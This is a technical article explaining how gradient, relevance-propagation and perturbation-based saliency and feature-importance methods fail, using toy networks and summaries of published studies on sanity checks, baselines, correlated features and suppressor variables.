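After rescaling, the modified form gives the same scores it gave earlier for a network in which x1 and x2 really could move the output ten times as far, even though rescaling has not changed this network's function. The cancelling form has the opposite weakness, since its scores stay the same even after a real change in the output weight. Adding up the absolute path products without first dividing them into shares avoids both problems. The scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 before and after rescaling, but they do change after a real change in the output weight. Pizarroso and colleagues describe Garson's algorithm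 in roughly these terms, which adds another version to those in circulation.

Rescaling a hidden unit doesn't change relevance propagation's scores under the basic rule, but it can under the epsilon rule. With ε = 1, x3 scored 0.1 at (1, 1, 0.5). Setting c = 10 for h2 raises the sum inside h2 from 0.5 to 5, so the same ε absorbs a much smaller fraction of the relevance and x3's score rises to 0.25.

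The rescaling argument is exact only for ReLU and similar functions. Ecologists mostly used Garson's algorithm on networks with S-shaped hidden units, which cannot be rescaled this way because multiplying the sum inside an S-shaped unit changes the shape of its response. Even in ReLU networks, training often penalises large weights, which favours one scaling over the others. A modified Garson score then depends partly on that penalty.

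### Flat gradients

The gradients of x1 and x2 are zero at (1, 1, 0.5) because h1 is inactive there. This is saturation, and it doesn't require two inputs that can replace each other. Nielsen and colleagues give an example with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

For every x above 1, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. At x = 2, the zero gradient makes the input look irrelevant, but setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. A perturbation map with a baseline of zero therefore detects the input's effect. Such a map would miss x1 and x2 in the small network if it removed them one at a time, because that network combines saturation with redundancy.

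Explaining a probability instead of a logit adds another source of saturation. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p · (1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. It scales every value in a map equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. But when maps are averaged over a dataset, the cases the network is most certain about contribute almost nothing.

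A zero gradient correctly shows that a slight change to an input would have no effect, but the input may still have contributed to the output. Gradient times input and the basic rule of relevance propagation have the same problem, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT avoid it in this case.

### Noisy gradients

Gradients can also be large and unstable where the output hardly changes. Depth makes this easy to produce. Two ReLU units can turn an input between 0 and 1 into a tent shape:

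t(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

The result is a tent shape that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes to 0.5, then falls back to 0. Passing it through a second pair of units gives two tents, and ten successive pairs give 512 tents, whose slopes alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. If a network outputs x plus one hundredth of this zigzag, its output is never more than 0.01 away from x, but its gradient alternates between 11.24 and −9.24, changing sign about every thousandth of a unit. A perturbation that sets x to zero gives a score within 0.01 of x.

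Pizarroso and colleagues argue that networks that predict precisely enough will have the same derivatives, whatever their structure and training. The zigzag is a counterexample. A network that outputs x has a gradient of 1 everywhere, and the zigzag makes almost identical predictions with different gradients.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier evidence that the gradients of deep ReLU networks have statistics resembling noise. It adds that gradient times input inherits the noise, as do integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to a lesser degree. The noise is a property of the network's function, not an error in the calculation, so the plain gradient is faithful to the slope at the exact input. But few people looking at a heatmap want to know how the network behaves only within a region a thousandth of a unit wide.

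### A term that every class shares

Only the differences between the logits matter to the softmax function. If z_k is the logit of class k and g(x) is any function of the input, then

exp(z_k + g(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j + g(x)) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

because exp(g(x)) is a factor of both the numerator and the denominator. Adding g(x) to every logit therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged, for every possible input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything at all. Srinivas and Fleuret used this argument against reading logit gradients as explanations of a classification.

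Suppose the small network's output is the logit of class A, and class B always has a logit of 0. At (1, 1, 0.5), the logits are 1.5 and 0, and the probability of A is 0.818. Adding 10 · x1 to both logits raises them to 11.5 and 10 but leaves the probability at 0.818. The table compares the scores of x1 in the two networks, where removal sets x1 to zero.

| Score of x1 | Original | With 10 · x1 added to both logits |
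|---|---|---|
| Gradient of A's logit | 0 | 10 |
| Fall in A's logit when x1 is removed | 0 | 10 |
| Gradient of A's probability | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in A's probability when x1 is removed | 0 | 0 |

A perturbation-based map that measures changes in a logit fails in the same way as a gradient. The failure depends on which output the map explains, so switching from weights to perturbations does not fix it. Zintgraf and colleagues' log-odds scores avoid it because they are calculated from probabilities.

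Logits can contain a shared term, but it does not follow that trained networks have a large one. Still, the usual training objective for classifiers depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly keep such a term small. Subtracting the average logit over all classes removes any shared term. So does explaining the difference between two logits, which suits a question such as "why a dog and not a cat?" Both methods also avoid the extra saturation of probabilities. However, they count evidence against the other classes as evidence for the chosen one, and avoiding this was the original reason for preferring a single logit.

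### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

A map that explains a trained network should change if the training is undone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based the parameter-randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on this idea. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They tested Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

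Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, but barely changed those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high with absolute values, but fell to about zero almost at once with signed scores. The similarity persisted partly because both methods multiply by the input, so the image's structure remains in the map even when the other factor is random.

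In a related test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks were over 95% accurate on the training pictures but no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the insensitive maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a network. They also showed how edges can appear in a gradient map even if the network's filter is random. In a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter across the picture, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLU units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area but changes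 at an edge, so the edge stands out in the map.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug in the experiment's code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical for early layers. In their own run, the guided backpropagation map still didn't change when they randomised only the last layer, which turns features into class scores.

### Why some rules lose the later layers

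Sixt and colleagues found that many other methods have the same problem as guided backpropagation, and they explained why for many of them. The clearest case is the relevance propagation rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which counts only positive contributions. Ignoring biases, this rule divides each unit's relevance into nonnegative shares that add up to 1.

Suppose a network has two units, A and B, in every layer. In the backward pass, A passes 0.7 of its relevance to the A below and 0.3 to the B below, while B passes 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. One class starts with all its relevance on A, and another starts with all of it on B.

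| Layers passed | First class (A, B) | Second class (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

Mixing at each layer removes 70% of the remaining difference in relevance between the two classes, so after five layers their maps are practically the same. Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit keeps a share of 1.5 and passes −0.5 across, the shares still add up to 1, but the difference doubles at every layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The class being explained can then change only the map's overall size or sign, and normalising the map for display removes differences in size.

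They tested this on a small six-layer network and on two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images. In one experiment, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with pairs of random vectors and measured how similar the vectors became as they were propagated back toward the input. For nearly all the modified rules, including relevance propagation with α = 2 and β = −1, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic rule of relevance propagation, which amounts to gradient times input. With α = 5 and β = −4, the vectors converged less strongly on VGG-16, but such large values also made the maps noisy.

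Sixt and colleagues used DeepLIFT to test the mechanism. Their version keeps positive and negative contributions separate but lets each influence the other in the linear layers. When they blocked that interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

In another experiment, which used no random weights, the researchers made maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one, using the same trained network and picture. They compared the two maps with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. In a picture containing a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule produced almost indistinguishable maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel". For someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over another, such similarity is a more direct failure than insensitivity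 to random weights.

Combining rules can partly help. One common combination uses the basic rule in the last, fully connected layers and the α-β rule in the convolutional layers below. On VGG-16, the maps then changed with the weights, but mostly whole areas became stronger or weaker while the fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem. Sixt and colleagues concede that the problem may matter little in some applications. Brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, contain local signs of the disease and no competing object to classify.

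The matrix argument doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which deletes negative values during the backward pass instead of multiplying by non-negative shares. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) attributes the insensitivity of both groups of methods to an alignment between the input and the values that travel back through the layers. It predicts that a map will change if a change in the weights destroys this alignment.

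None of this applies to the plain gradient, integrated gradients or methods that only run the network on altered inputs. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that DeepLIFT and the methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified responded to randomisation.

### Disputes over the randomisation test

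One objection is that when a photograph shows a single object, maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it simply because nothing else is there. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to name one or the other. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this test as well as the plain gradient did.

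This result is compatible with the cat and dog example. Networks trained for different tasks can differ in every layer, including the early ones, which do affect guided backpropagation's maps. When one network's maps explain two classes, the early layers are the same for both, so only the later layers can make the maps differ. Yona and Greenfeld's test shows that guided backpropagation is more than an edge detector, but its maps still lack the information from the later layers.

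Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped to invent relevance propagation, criticize the scoring. SSIM depends on how far two maps vary together, and a map of fresh random numbers doesn't vary systematically with any other map. Pure noise therefore gets an almost perfect score, and a method with noisy gradients gets credit for its noise. The result for integrated gradients also depends on the scoring. Binder and colleagues cite a note by Sundararajan and Taly in which the method passes once the comparison keeps the signs, and Adebayo and colleagues' own signed correlations suggest the same.

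Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when layers are randomised from the top down. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a pixel, later layers can't use it, whether their weights are trained or random, so its score should stay near zero. In ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers carry much of the signal past a randomised layer, and the class scores before and after randomisation were still clearly correlated. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one.

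Because of these arguments, the test can't be used to rank methods by how much their maps change. But the arguments don't justify a rule that gives a cat and a dog the same map, since the lower layers respond to both animals and no weights have been randomised. Binder and colleagues themselves accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map at all.

Such a check can be very easy to pass. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, randomise one layer at a time and count a map as sensitive to that layer if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99. They took this threshold from a scale of perceived image quality on which 0.99 and above means "excellent". A barely visible change is therefore enough to pass, and a map of pure noise would pass easily.

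*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two repairs, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops further. One averages maps over noisy copies to reduce the effect of gradient noise. The other drops the comparison between pairs of maps and measures how much more complex a map becomes when every weight is random. A map of pure noise should not become more complex, because it is just as complex before randomisation as after.

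Researchers still use the original test, including on perturbation-based maps. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied it to a method based on random masks, whose maps correlated weakly with the originals after the weights were randomised from the top, from the bottom or in single layers. Passing is easier for such a method than for a backward rule, because its scores come from the network's outputs, which change when the weights do.

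The newest proposal, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), examines the backward calculation instead of the finished map. It treats relevance as travelling along many possible routes from the output to the inputs, and measures the distance between the distributions of routes in a trained and a randomised network. These distributions can differ clearly even when the maps look alike. The calculation therefore contains some information about the later layers that is lost when the routes are added up into one score per pixel. A researcher with access to the routes could use this information, but it is unavailable to a doctor who sees only the heatmap.

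## What do perturbation-based maps miss?

The failures of perturbation-based maps come from the design of the experiment. A poor choice of which inputs to change, what values to replace them with, or which output to measure can hide a real effect or create a false one.

### Inputs that can replace each other

When the small network's input is (1, 1, 0.5), removing x1 or x2 alone doesn't change the output, so each gets a score of 0, although together they contribute 1 of the total output of 1.5. Shrikumar and colleagues use this part of the network to show that perturbation can underestimate inputs whose contribution has saturated.

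When an output needs two inputs at once, removing them one at a time causes the opposite error: their joint effect is counted twice, as in the earlier example of the product x1 · x2.

Removing inputs in pairs exposes redundancy between two inputs. But if any one of three inputs can sustain the output alone, removing any two leaves the output intact, and only removing all three changes it. A picture divided into 49 regions has 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples, so the experimenter has to select plausible groups to test, as Ivanovs and colleagues point out.

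Shapley values average the effect of removing each input over all orders of removal, which gives x1, x2 and x3 a score of 0.5 each. x1 and x2 no longer score zero, but the equal scores don't show that only x3 lowers the output when removed by itself. A doctor who wants to know whether one missing measurement would change a diagnosis needs the single-removal scores, so there is a good case for reporting them alongside Shapley values.

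Random masks solve the redundancy problem only if they hide enough of the input. Suppose each input stays visible with probability p. The score of x1 then exceeds that of an irrelevant input by (1 − p)², because x1 makes a difference only when x2 is hidden. For x3, the excess is 0.5 · (1 − p). Both excesses are 0.25 at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.9 they are 0.01 and 0.05, so x1 again looks much less important than x3.

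*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes a related effect in images. When random masks leave an irrelevant region visible together with a relevant one, the irrelevant region gets some of the credit. The more often this happens, the closer the two regions' scores become.

### The baseline decides the score

The table shows how much the small network's output drops from 1.5 when one input changes and the others stay the same.

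| New value | Fall for x1 | Fall for x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Only x3 matters with a baseline of 0, and only x1 matters with a baseline of −0.5. Setting x1 to 0 leaves x1 + x2 at 1, where h1 starts to switch on, whereas setting x1 to −1 lowers the sum to 0 and raises h1 to 1. The output depends on x3 only through its absolute value, so setting x3 to −0.5 gives the same output as setting it to 0.5, and setting it to −1 raises the output.

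An input that already equals the baseline always scores zero. Covering a black region with a black patch changes nothing, however much the network relies on that region being black.

Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they used zero, the value of the background. For DNA sequences, they either used the usual frequencies of the four letters or averaged the results over several shuffled copies of the sequence. Their advice was for DeepLIFT, but it applies equally well to perturbation. Averaging makes a map less dependent on any single baseline, but the average may match none of the individual results, as when the scores of 0.5 and 0 for x3 average to 0.25.

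Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist to make authors state them.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the baseline matters for photographs. They made LIME maps for ResNet-50 using eight different colours for the hidden regions, and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed only slightly more than random rankings would.

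### Inputs unlike anything in training

The colour matters so much partly because the network responds to the patches themselves. Jain and colleagues blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. When they hid a random half of each picture, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of black squares resembles.

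The answers also changed quickly when the researchers hid the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new answers were largely unrelated to the original one. A fall in the class score therefore reflects both the loss of what the patch covered and the effect of the black square itself.

Adding one hidden unit to the toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data, and the new unit is h4 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5), with an output weight of 10. No real case activates h4, so it changes no prediction, and training errors can't correct it. But setting x2 to zero at (1, 1, 0.5) raises h4 to 0.5 and the output from 1.5 to 6.5. The removal score of x2 is then −5, entirely because of a unit that real inputs never activate. Adding h4 doesn't change the gradient at the original input, because h4 is inactive there.

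In a medical example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking regions that didn't matter for the diagnosis pushed a classifier towards "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A map made with such masks could mark healthy tissue as evidence of disease.

Replacing regions with something softer than grey doesn't necessarily help. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) counts greyed-out regions, blurs and added noise as off-distribution. Someone can also build a model that behaves differently on artificial inputs so that its maps look harmless.

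One remedy is to train the network on masked pictures. When Jain and colleagues hid half the patches during training, ResNet-50's answers became much more stable under masking. But retraining produces a different network, and a map of it may not describe the network already in use.

Vision transformers allow cleaner removal because they split a picture into patches and process each as a separate token, so the experimenter can drop a token instead of painting over the patch. In Jain and colleagues' transformer, the prediction mostly stayed the same even with large parts of the picture removed, and when it changed, the new prediction was usually related to the original. Dropping tokens needs no baseline colour, so the LIME maps couldn't vary with colour. This method works only in architectures that accept an incomplete set of patches.

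The 2026 paper on missingness bias proposes a correction called MCal, which recalibrates the model to undo the shift in class proportions that masking causes. But correct proportions over many masked scans don't guarantee a correct score for one patch in one scan.

*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) explains that generative methods learn to fill the masked region according to the distribution of the original data. But the result can look natural and still be unlike real data, as the 2021 paper on off-distribution inputs points out.

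Even a perfect replacement limits what the map can show. In the toy network with h4, x1 is 1 and the two inputs are always equal, so the only realistic replacement for x2 is 1. The removal score changes from −5 to 0, but the map then gives no information about x2. The more closely inputs depend on each other, the less an experimenter can change one without making the whole input unrealistic.

### Shuffling correlated variables

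Shuffling a variable also breaks its links with the other variables. If a dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Hooker and Mentch (2019) use this example in *Please Stop Permuting Features* to argue that shuffling forces a model to extrapolate, or make predictions where it has seen little or no data.

They tested the argument with data from a formula they knew:

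y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0 · x6 + 0.5 · x7 + 0.8 · x8 + 1.2 · x9 + 1.5 · x10 + noise

All ten variables ranged from 0 to 1. When they were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and neural networks with 20 hidden units. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling still ranked the variables correctly for the linear models. For the forests and neural networks, it ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. More data reduced this inflation but did not remove it when the correlation was strong.

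Hooker and Mentch traced the neural networks' errors to unstable extrapolation. They trained 100 networks on data in which x1 and x2 were strongly correlated but only x1 affected the output. The networks' predictions varied much more in regions without data. Shuffling a variable moves many cases into those regions, where fluctuations in the predictions can look like an effect of that variable.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-variable test with different software. Their random forests still inflated the importance of x1 and x2, but their neural networks gave both variables about the same importance as when they were independent. Neural networks therefore don't always inflate importance in this test, and whether one does probably depends on how it extrapolates.

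Borgonovo and colleagues nevertheless count the neural networks' scores as wrong because their standard differs from that of Hooker and Mentch, who compare the ranking with the coefficients in the formula. Borgonovo and colleagues want each score to measure a variable's unique information, meaning what the other variables don't already provide. By that standard, the importance of x1, measured as the rise in squared error, should fall from 0.17 to about 0.03 when its correlation with x2 goes from 0 to 0.9. A score of 0.17 is still suitable for someone who only wants to know how strongly the network responds to x1.

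To measure unique information, they shuffle only the part of a variable that the others can't predict:

1. Convert every variable to a bell-shaped scale, keeping the order of its values.
2. Predict the variable of interest from all the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted variables are jointly normal. In the ten-variable test, the procedure brought the neural networks' scores close to the intended values.

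On a dataset of Boston house prices, extrapolation produced absurd results. For a linear regression with interaction terms, shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. The restricted shuffle raised the error by 0.72. SHAP had a similar problem. With prices in thousands of dollars, it gave a score of 448 to the property tax rate of a house worth 8.8, and the calculation used an implausible prediction of −1,000 for that house.

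The evidence is less clear for the neural network on the same data. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the effect of extrapolation as low, but also report that one variable's importance was about 300% higher with free shuffling than with their restricted shuffle.

Hooker and Mentch compare four alternatives to shuffling alone:

- draw the variable's new values from its distribution given the others
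- drop the variable and retrain the model
- shuffle the variable and retrain
- draw conditional values and retrain

All four methods rank the variables similarly and give correlated variables less importance. They also take more computation, since each requires a new model, an estimate of how the variables depend on each other, or both.

Scores for single variables still can't measure what x1 and x2 contribute jointly. At a correlation of 0.9, their conditional scores sum to about 0.07, but moving both values together from one case to another would raise the squared error by about 0.63, because x1 and x2 usually rise and fall together and their effects add up. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing or shuffling pairs jointly and retraining.

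Gradients avoid extrapolation because they describe the model at real inputs. However, Hooker and Mentch note that gradients can miss a threshold that lies away from all observed cases, even if the predictions on either side of it differ greatly.

### Patch size and shape

An occlusion map can only show effects that fit its patch. We can place the three inputs of the original small network side by side, like pixels in a row, and slide patches of different widths along them. Each patch sets the inputs under it to zero, and each input's score is the average fall in output over the patches that cover it.

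| Patch width | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a patch of width 1, x3 ranks first. With width 2 it ranks last, and with width 3 all the inputs tie. The scores also depend on the order of the inputs. If x3 lay between x1 and x2, no patch of width 2 could cover x1 and x2 together. Every input would then score 0.5, but x1 and x2 would get that score only because the patch also covered x3.

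Square patches have the same difficulty with redundant features in opposite corners of a picture. LIME can hide its superpixels in any combination, but it may still split an object with several colours into several superpixels.

Smaller pieces can also make maps worse. In *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*, random-mask maps became dimmer when the grid cut important features into slices that were harder to recognise. With more than 100 cells, the maps also became noisier because irrelevant cells picked up credit from their neighbours. Comparing several patch sizes shows which findings depend on size, but halving a square patch's width roughly quadruples the number needed to cover the picture.

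### Effects that the softmax hides

A perturbation map, like a gradient, can miss a large loss of evidence when the class probability is saturated. Suppose a network has two classes with logits 10 apart, so the leading class has a probability of 0.99995. Hiding one patch lowers the leading class's logit by 3, but its probability falls only to 0.99909. If the logits were 1 apart, the same loss would lower the probability from 0.73 to 0.12, a drop about 700 times as large.

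The softmax can also make independent inputs look redundant. Suppose four patches each add 3 to the leading class's logit. Hiding any one of them lowers the probability by less than 0.001, but hiding all four lowers it to 0.12. A map made by hiding one patch at a time would make all four look unimportant, even though each adds the same amount to the logit regardless of the others.

Measuring the difference between the logits, or the log odds, gives all four patches equal scores that reflect their full effect. Probabilities are still the right choice if the only question is whether hiding the patch would change the decision, because with a lead of 10 logits it wouldn't.

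### Five methods on Atari games

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) compared perturbation methods on four networks that play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Each network received the last four frames of the game, reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels. For every possible action, it produced a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward after taking it.

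The researchers tested occlusion, RISE's random masks, LIME, and two methods designed for game-playing networks, Noise Sensitivity and SARFA. Noise Sensitivity blurs a small circle and adds up the squared changes in all the Q-values. SARFA scores a region highly if altering it lowers the chosen action's softmax probability without much changing the relative probabilities of the other actions.

The parameter-randomisation test was first applied to 1,000 game states per network, with three measures of how similar the maps remained after the weights were randomised. Maps from occlusion, random masks and SARFA depended on the trained weights about as much as those from the best gradient and relevance methods in earlier studies.

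Noise Sensitivity did not pass the test, because its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. Using black circles instead of blurred ones hardly helped, but scoring only the Q-value of the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the weights. The researchers concluded that the original formula picks up a general disturbance in the outputs.

Some algebra makes this plausible. If blurring changes the last hidden layer by a vector d, and W is the output layer's weight matrix, the Q-values change by Wd. A random W tends to stretch different vectors by similar amounts, at least when there are many actions, so the squared length of Wd depends mostly on the length of d. The change in one Q-value also depends on the direction of d relative to that action's weights, and randomising W destroys this relationship.

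LIME failed only one of the three measures, the one that compares the edges in two maps. LIME uses the same superpixels for a given frame whatever the network's weights are, so the superpixel borders produce the same edges in every map. Huber and colleagues think this explains the high similarity better than a lack of dependence on the weights does, and LIME's good results on the other two measures support this explanation.

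Next, they checked whether the highest-ranked pixels drove the output. They started from a frame of black or random noise, restored the original pixels in the order each map ranked them, and measured how quickly the output rose. The table gives the results for the chosen action's Q-value, where higher is better.

| Map | Pac-Man, from black | Pac-Man, from noise | Frostbite, from black | Frostbite, from noise |
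|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Black patches worked well only when the test started from a black frame, and grey patches only when it started from noise, whose average is grey. Otherwise, neither did better than random scores. The test therefore has its own baseline problem. Black patches do have a clear meaning in these games, though, because most backgrounds are nearly black and a black patch effectively deletes an object.

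Blurring didn't remove the dependence. For Pac-Man, the researchers also measured the chosen action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average over all actions. SARFA scored 1.70 from black and −0.74 from noise with black circles, and 0.23 and 1.12 with blurred circles. Random masks came closest to working in every condition, but fell well short of occlusion and SARFA with suitable settings. Breakout was an exception, with LIME ahead on most measures.

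Before these comparisons, Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten game states. Occlusion did best with one-pixel patches, but each map took about 11 seconds, so the main comparison used 2 × 2 patches, which took under 3 seconds. Applying a softmax to the Q-values lowered the combined score of black one-pixel patches from 6.76 to 3.42. This drop may have a cause other than saturation, because a softmax also removes any change that all the Q-values share, and maps that found such changes got a higher combined score.

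Those shared changes show how promising the whole situation is, while differences between Q-values determine the next move. Occlusion did best at finding pixels that affected all the Q-values together, and SARFA did best at finding pixels that affected the differences between them. In Pac-Man, the other methods often highlighted the score display, which helps to predict future reward but isn't needed to choose a move. None of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at highlighted it.

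## Do the maps describe the network or the data it was trained on?

A map that correctly describes a network can still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. The network may depend heavily on an input that is unrelated to what it predicts and ignore one that is closely related. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the hypothetical example of a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. Even if the classifier is excellent at recognising a mental state, the surgeon could cut the wrong areas and miss the right ones.

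### An input that only cancels noise

Their simplest example has two measurement channels (its inputs are unrelated to those of the small network). The signal s is 1 in one experimental condition and −1 in the other. The first channel records the signal plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

With x2 alone, nobody could do better than guess the condition. With x1 alone, a large disturbance hides most of the signal. The best linear model subtracts one from the other:

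y = x1 − x2 = s + d − d = s

The weights are 1 and −1, so a weight-based map ranks the two channels equally. Perturbation also gives x2 a large score. If s = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 4, and setting x2 to zero raises it by 3. If s = −1 and d = 3, setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting x2 to zero raises it by 3, so x2 ranks first.

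Both maps describe the model correctly, because its output depends on x2. This dependence does not mean that the second channel picks up the signal. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor.

In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the classifier gives the suppressor twice the weight of the informative channel. Alone, the informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and the suppressor has a correlation of 0.04, but their weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92.

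*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes how a map could mislead a doctor. In its example, the level of a substance in the blood indicates a disease, and the normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A map would then show that sex influences the diagnosis, and a doctor might wrongly infer that sex affects the risk of disease.

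The copyright tag in the horse pictures was a different kind of problem, because the tag did occur more often with horses in that dataset and so predicted the label by itself. A map highlights both kinds of input in the same way, so the only way to tell them apart is to check the data.

### From weights to activation patterns

The weights describe how to extract the signal from the channels. To find out which channels contain the signal, Haufe and colleagues reverse the direction and write each channel as a multiple of the model's output plus a remainder:

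x_j = a_j · y + remainder

They require the remainder to be uncorrelated with y. The covariance of x_j and y is then a_j times the variance of y, which gives

a_j = Cov(x_j, y) / Var(y)

The values a_j form the activation pattern. For a model with several outputs, the same calculation in matrix form is

A = Σ_x · W · Σ_y⁻¹

where W contains the weights, Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_y is that of the outputs. In the example, y equals s, and d varies independently of s, so the activation pattern is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

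The conversion applies to linear models, and if a model has several outputs, they must be linearly independent. The pattern also depends on how well the model has isolated the signal. Suppose d has a standard deviation of 3 and a poorly trained model calculates x1 − 0.5 · x2. Half of the disturbance remains in the output, and the pattern becomes 1.69 for x1 and 1.38 for x2. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

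If the inputs are uncorrelated, each input's pattern value is proportional to its weight times its variance, so an input with zero weight also has a pattern value of zero. Haufe and colleagues say that brain recordings rarely meet this condition. They simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a signal and a stronger disturbance overlapped in one corner of the grid. The weights of three linear classifiers had correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 with the true distribution of the signal, while the activation patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. The two higher correlations for weights came from classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights, but even these classifiers gave large weights to a corner that contained only the disturbance.

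They also extracted five rhythms from the EEG of a resting person. A single electrical source in the brain could reproduce each activation pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98. For the weights, the best correlations were only 0.27 to 0.56.

Researchers now use the same covariance with nonlinear models. *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* calculates it between each voxel's brightness and the predictions built on a convolutional network, across participants. Poorer predicted cognition was associated with shrunken grey matter and larger fluid-filled spaces, consistent with other research on ageing. Covariance can always be calculated, but it only measures straight-line relationships. The small network's output rises with the absolute value of x3, so if positive and negative values of x3 are equally common and equally large, their covariance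 with the output is zero.

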